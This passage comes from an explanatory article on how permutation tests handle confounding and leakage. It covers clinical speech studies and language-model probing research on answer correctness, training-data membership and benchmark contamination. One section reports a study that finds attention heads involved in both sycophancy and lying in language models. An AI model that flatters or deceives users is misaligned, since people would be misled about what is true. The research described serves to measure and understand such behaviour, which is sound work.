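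Their clinical example used 6,016 speech measurements from 126 people to detect ADHD. A random forest had an AUC of 0.71. Adjusting for age, sex, education and depression score raised it to 0.86, and adjusting for depression alone raised it to 0.91. The depression score had a 0.61 correlation with the diagnosis, so the adjusted classifier was probably detecting depression.

A score can rise after adjustment because of leakage or because removing the confounder uncovers a hidden signal, as in the masked example. Hamdan and colleagues propose a check that separates the two. The analyst shuffles each feature across people, which destroys any real information, then adjusts, trains and scores as before. Any score above chance must come from the adjustment. Shuffled features gave an AUC of 0.84 in the speech data after adjustment for depression, and 0.99 in the bank data.

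The check can miss leakage that depends on the joint distribution of the feature and the confounder, because free shuffling changes that distribution. In one simulation, adjustment raised the share of variance explained from 0.29 to 0.42 although the feature had no real relationship with the target. The freely shuffled feature gave about zero. Shuffling the feature within each value of the confounder preserved the joint distribution and reproduced the increase. This version of the check is therefore better when the confounder has only a few values.

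In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025) tried to predict 66 measures of mental performance from 264 speech features in 231 healthy people, adjusting for sex, age and education. Only two measures, both completion times on a test of connecting numbered circles, gave results worth reporting, and those predictions got worse without the adjustment. They then shuffled the features 1,000 times and reran the whole analysis, including the adjustment, so that leakage would show up in the baseline too. The model for one of the times explained 26% of the variance but had a p-value of 0.20, while the model for the other explained 20.5%, with a p-value of 0.017. They write that, without these extra analyses, they would have reported a link that fitted the earlier literature well.

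### Which route suits which data

When there are a few large strata, shuffling within them is hard to improve on, because it is exact and needs no model. On the 400-person data it leads to the same conclusion as residual products, and with a suitable score it can also detect dependence that residual products miss.

With several confounders or a continuous one, residual products work better than restricted shuffling when the models are good. In the previous section's example, where the probability of illness rises linearly with C and the feature is C plus noise, shuffling within ten bins gave a false positive rate of about 40% with 40,000 people. A linear regression on C removes that confounding completely, so the residual-product test's false positive rate stays near 5%. Restricting the shuffle can also reduce power. In simulated gene-expression experiments, *Generalized shrinkage F-like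 statistics for testing an interaction term* found that free shuffling of residuals had almost twice the power of restricted shuffling in some cases with unequal variances.

If both models are wrong in the same way, the residual-product test rejects true conditional nulls too often, and more data make this worse. For example, if both miss the same curve and are typically off by 0.05, the bias is 0.0025. With 400 people and the first dataset's standard deviation of 0.006, a test at the 5% level then rejects a true conditional null about 11% of the time. With 40,000 people it rejects almost always. Flexible models reduce this risk but need more data to fit. When neither model can be trusted, shuffling between close neighbours is a better choice, as are weighted shuffles if good outside data exist on how risk depends on the confounder.

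Small samples are hardest to handle when there are many confounders. With 60 people and one binary confounder, within-stratum shuffling still works. With 60 people and 20 confounders, the strata are nearly empty, and no model that predicts diagnosis from all 20 will be reliable. The exact regression tests apply if the outcome is a continuous measurement and the linear model is believable, but they will have little power. Otherwise, researchers can either use background knowledge to choose the two or three confounders that matter most and adjust for those, or accept that the question can't be answered with these data.

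## Reading permutation tests in recent language-model studies

A language model converts a text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations to predict something about the text, such as whether a statement is true or whether the model saw the text during training. Training the probe doesn't change the model. If the probe does well on new texts, researchers conclude that the activations contain the information. They often shuffle the labels to check that the result isn't due to chance.

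Confounding is hard to avoid in these studies. A confounder makes free shuffling fail only if it is linked to both the features and the labels. The link to the features almost always exists here, because the model computes its activations from the whole text, so they reflect length, topic and style as well as truth. The two classes also often differ in these respects because of how researchers collect them. A language model that writes both correct and incorrect answers may make the correct ones longer. Harmful and harmless prompts may come from different collections. Texts from a model's training data are older than texts written after its training ended.

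### Questions to put to a reported test

1. What did the researchers shuffle, and what did they recompute after each shuffle? The null distribution allows for chance only in the steps they repeated.
2. Which cases could exchange labels? The researchers may have shuffled across the whole sample, only among similar cases, or in groups that move together.
3. Which links did the shuffle leave in place? The baseline reflects a confounder only if the confounder is still linked to the labels after the shuffle.
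4. Which claim does the p-value support? If a shuffle breaks the labels' links to length, topic and truth all at once, a low p-value is evidence that at least one of those links was real, but it doesn't show which.

### Correct and incorrect medical answers

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to tell correct medical answers from incorrect ones. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite 500 exam questions, each with its correct answer and one wrong answer, in four styles, including textbook prose and clinical shorthand. They trained the probes on four open models, using the textbook versions of 400 questions, and tested them on the other 100. The average AUC in textbook style was 0.775.

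They then shuffled the labels of the training texts and retrained the probes. The average AUC was 0.488, compared with 0.71 to 0.77 for the real labels. They concluded that the probe detects correctness, "not spurious structure in the hidden states".

The two figures aren't quite comparable. The 0.488 is an average over all probed layers, while the scores with real labels come from the best layer for each model and style. With shuffled labels, the best-layer scores range from 0.50 to 0.62 and average about 0.56. When a useless probe is tested on 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, its AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the best of about 15 layers will usually score above 0.5 by luck. The scores with real labels are still well above the best-layer scores with shuffled labels.

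The shuffle therefore rules out a pipeline that gives high scores whatever labels the probe learns from. A pipeline could do this if the true labels had leaked into the features, or if choosing the best layer on the test data had overfitted so badly that even a useless probe scored 0.7. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses the same kind of shuffle for a similarly limited purpose, to check that a probe couldn't have fitted just any target.

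But this shuffle can't detect every leak. If a question had appeared in both the training and test data, a probe could have recognised it and recalled its label. With shuffled training labels, it would have recalled a random label and scored about 0.5, as if there were no leak. Shuffling by person, as Chaibub Neto and colleagues did with phone recordings, detects such leaks because each person's shuffled label is the same in the training and test data. Mishra and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping both answers to a question on the same side of the split.

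The shuffle also can't rule out confounders, because it broke the labels' links to every property of the answers, not only to correctness. One such property was length. Sonnet's correct answers tended to be longer than its incorrect ones, and a classifier that used only the word count had an AUC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten texts. A probe that detected only length would also have fallen to an AUC of about 0.5 with shuffled labels.

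Mishra and colleagues report better evidence about length in their other experiments. The ranges in the table are across the four styles in the first row and across the four models in the third.

| Answers tested | AUC from word count alone | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's rewrites of the exam answers | 0.60 to 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.78 |
| Original exam answers, probe retrained on them | 0.52 | 0.65 |
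| Answers to patients' questions, with wrong versions made by minimal edits | 0.51 | 0.54 to 0.70 |
| Original answers from another exam, MedMCQA | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Length is almost no help in classifying the original exam answers, yet the probe still scores 0.65 on them, so it must be detecting something else as well. But that is 0.15 above guessing, compared with 0.28 on the textbook rewrites, so some of its score on the rewrites may have come from length or other traces of the rewriting.

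The MedMCQA results suggest the same thing. When Sonnet rewrote 100 of the questions and left the answers alone, the AUC stayed at 0.56. When it rewrote the answers too, the AUC rose to 0.73. Mishra and colleagues attribute the low score on the original items mainly to how the exam's wrong answers were written, but the loss of length as a clue may explain part of it.

Their design did control for topic. Every question appears once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one, so its topic can't predict the label. A shuffle could control for length in a similar way, by swapping a question's two labels only when its two answers are about equally long.

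Controlling for length can greatly change the conclusions. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audited two safety classifiers under 19 test conditions. With free shuffling, 17 conditions passed for one classifier and 12 for the other. With shuffling only among prompts of similar length, 6 and 7 passed.

### Shuffling within layers and by scenario

A result can also hold under a stricter shuffle. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) ranks attention heads, the components of a layer that move information between words, by their importance for sycophancy and for lying. It then counts how many heads appear near the top of both lists. In the smallest model, which has 208 heads, the two top-15 lists had 13 heads in common, where chance would give about one.

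Some layers may contain more important heads than others for both behaviours, which alone would make the lists overlap. The researchers therefore shuffled the head labels only within each layer, 10,000 times. The p-value was below 0.0001 in all eight models tested, so the concentration of important heads in certain layers doesn't explain the overlap. However, the shuffle controls only for layer. Heads that matter for almost every task would also appear on both lists, and detecting them would require comparing the lists with one from an unrelated task.

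Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, used a shuffle that keeps related prompts together. They tested whether a probe could predict from a model's activations how a piece of evidence bears on a particular causal question. For example, if two groups of schools had similar trends in sixth-grade mathematics scores before a policy began, this supports comparing their sixth-grade scores afterwards, but it isn't evidence about their ninth-grade scores. The probe chose among four labels: the evidence favors the condition in question, challenges it, leaves it unresolved, or addresses the wrong target.

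The probe was trained on 144 prompts from 18 study scenarios and tested on 49 pairs of new prompts. The two prompts in a pair contained identical evidence but asked different questions, so they had different labels. Depending on the model, the probe classified both prompts correctly in 18 to 21 pairs.

For each of 1,000 permutations, Kong and Li randomly renamed the labels in each training scenario, using the same renaming for all of that scenario's prompts. In one scenario, for example, every "favors" might become "challenges" and every "challenges" might become "wrong target". They then refitted the probe and tested it on the real pairs. The p-value was 0.001 for all three models, about the smallest that 1,000 permutations allow.

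Prompts from the same scenario that shared a label before the renaming still share one afterwards, so the shuffle accounts for their similarity, just as shuffling by person accounts for the similarity between one person's repeated recordings.

The renaming doesn't control for wording, though. If the evidence in "challenges" prompts tends to sound negative, a probe could beat the renamed baseline by learning this from some scenarios and applying it to others. Wording did carry information here, because when the researchers gave one of the models only the evidence, without the question, the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.498, while guessing gives no more than a third.

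Kong and Li controlled for the wording of the evidence by using pairs of prompts with the same evidence but different labels. A probe that relies on the evidence alone must give both prompts the same label, so it gets at least one wrong. The evidence-only probe got no pairs right, whereas the probe that used the full prompts got 21 of 49 right for the same model. Classifiers trained on the text, without that model's activations, got at most four. The p-value supports the claim that the activations contain information about the labels that carries over to new scenarios. The results on the pairs support the further claim that this information concerns the match between evidence and question.

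### Texts the model may have seen in training

If a language model is given a document that was also in its training data, it may answer from memory instead of reading the document. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this by comparing a model's activations with and without a passage in the prompt. Using 250 Wikipedia passages and nine models, they trained a classifier to tell from the change in activations whether a passage came from the training data. Its AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for standard methods that use only the probabilities a model assigns to words.

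The researchers shuffled the labels ten times and reran the classification each time, and every AUC was within 0.05 of 0.5. Ten shuffles are too few for a small p-value, but they are enough to support the researchers' conclusion that the classifier wasn't overfitting.

They tested the effect of topic separately. They matched each passage from the training data with the most similar passage from outside it, which raised the average similarity of the two groups from 0.32 to 0.51. When they repeated the analysis on the matched passages for three models, the AUC changed by −0.004, +0.020 and −0.058. Differences in topic therefore seem to explain little of the result, although the matching was far from exact.

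The control for topic doesn't control for date. All the passages from the training data predate 20 March 2017, and all the others are from after 1 February 2018, so no matched pair can share a date. Shuffling labels within dates would change nothing, because all the passages from the same date have the same label.

In an appendix, Yu and colleagues also cite the shuffled scores as evidence against surface confounds, arguing that the scores wouldn't fall to 0.5 if such confounds drove the result. This is a mistake, because in the 400-person data free shuffling gave a baseline of 50% even for a classifier that followed only the confounder. Yu and colleagues also point out that comparisons of the model's outputs with and without the passage predict the labels poorly. But those comparisons measure how the passage changes the model's output, which is little evidence of how the two groups of passages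 differ as texts.

A direct check is to train a classifier on the passages without using the model. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) recounts how Das and colleagues did this for several widely used tests of whether a text was in a model's training data, including the benchmark that supplied Yu and colleagues' passages. Their "blind" classifier did well because the benchmark's creators had split the texts by date, so the two groups differed in topic and style. Braun repeated the check with a different blind classifier, which was about 86% accurate on the same benchmark.

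Braun also reports that a probe by Liu and colleagues had an AUC of 0.698 on this benchmark but only 0.540 and 0.519 on models whose training data Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated. In those tests both groups of texts came from the same dataset, with no split by date. Part of the drop may instead be because those models had seen the contaminated texts only once or twice.

Yu and colleagues had a similar result on a third dataset, with an AUC of 0.49 to 0.55. They attribute this to the two groups coming from different sources, but a difference in source normally makes groups easier to separate. For this dataset they cite an evaluation by Duan and colleagues, which Braun describes as comparing the training and test parts of a single collection. If that description fits the data Yu and colleagues used, their method may detect little when the two groups contain similar texts.

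### Benchmark contamination

Benchmark contamination occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data, so that its score partly reflects memory. Braun looks for it by training probes to separate a suspect set, taken from the benchmark, from a reference set of items that the model is unlikely to have seen. The two sets must be exchangeable. If there were no contamination, someone who saw only the text of an item should do no better than chance at saying which set it came from. Braun lists three ways to achieve this:

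- Split one pool of items at random before training, and put only one half into the training data. The randomisation makes the two halves exchangeable, but only someone who controls the training can do it.
- Commission a new set of items that match the originals. The researchers behind GSM1k did this for GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, matching the share of people who solve each problem, the number of steps and the size of the answer. The sets are exchangeable only as far as the matching is complete.
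- Use the training and held-out parts of the same collection of text. This is also approximate, because some collections are ordered by date.

Neither splitting by date nor taking the two sets from different sources meets the requirement. Most benchmarks have no suitable reference set, so researchers can't yet apply Braun's method to them.

In Oren and colleagues' test, exchangeability comes from the design of the benchmark. They shuffle the order of the questions in the file rather than the labels. If a model wasn't trained on the file, the published order should be no more likely than any other to get the highest probability. If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than almost all the shuffled ones, it was probably trained on the file. Every shuffle contains the same questions, so their length, topic and date can't affect the comparison. The published order has to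 be arbitrary, though, because any model might assign a higher probability to a file sorted by subject than to its shuffles. The test also misses contamination from paraphrases or from questions that appear separately in the training data.

Braun's own procedure begins with a blind classifier. Simply subtracting its accuracy from the probe's can produce false positives. In simulations without contamination, a test based on the largest gap at any layer gave a false positive 3% of the time when the blind classifier had 96 features and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. The larger classifier learned less from the same data, so its accuracy fell from 65% to 57% and the gap looked like a sign of memory. Any study that compares a probe with a text classifier can have this problem if the text classifier has too little data to learn from.

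Braun instead measures how the probe's accuracy varies from layer to layer, which cancels anything that raises it equally at every layer. The effect of surface differences between the suspect and reference sets can also vary between layers, so Braun divides part of the reference set into two groups that differ in some surface property and measures how well a probe separates them at each layer. Neither group should contain memorised items, so the result estimates the effect of surface differences alone. Braun subtracts this estimate from the score and tests the difference by shuffling the suspect and reference labels, refitting the probes each time.

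In six audits of small open models, the only two significant scores came from the benchmark split by date. Braun drew no conclusion from them because the blind classifier could already tell the two sets apart. The other four audits compared parts of a single text collection, where the blind classifier was 49% to 52% accurate, and none of their scores was significant.

The last test used more of Oren and colleagues' contaminated models. They had inserted a random subset of the questions in PIQA, a benchmark of physical reasoning, into the training data 7 or 50 times. Because they chose the subset at random, the questions they left out form an exchangeable reference set, and the blind classifier was only 51% to 52% accurate. Braun ran the test with the full text of each record and with the question alone.

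| Copies in the training data | Text given to the model | p, correction treated as exact | p, uncertainty of the correction included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |

There are reasons to doubt that the p-value of 0.0075 reflects a real detection. It comes from the model that saw the questions 7 times, while the model that saw them 50 times gave no significant result. With the question only, the score for the same items had the opposite sign.

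The main reason is that the correction is an estimate that depends on a random division of the reference set. Braun repeated the division with eight random seeds and found that the correction's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution. The permutation test left out this variation because it used the same correction in every shuffle.

Braun then added random noise of the same size to each shuffled score. For the apparent detection, the ratio was 1.31, so the noise made the null distribution √(1 + 1.31²) ≈ 1.65 times as wide. By a normal approximation, a p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a score about 2.4 standard deviations above the null mean. After the widening, the score is only about 1.5 standard deviations above it, which gives a p-value of about 0.07, close to Braun's reported 0.0745. The added noise assumes that errors in the correction are normally distributed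 and independent of the shuffled scores, and Braun says neither assumption is established. Braun gave no verdict on this result either.
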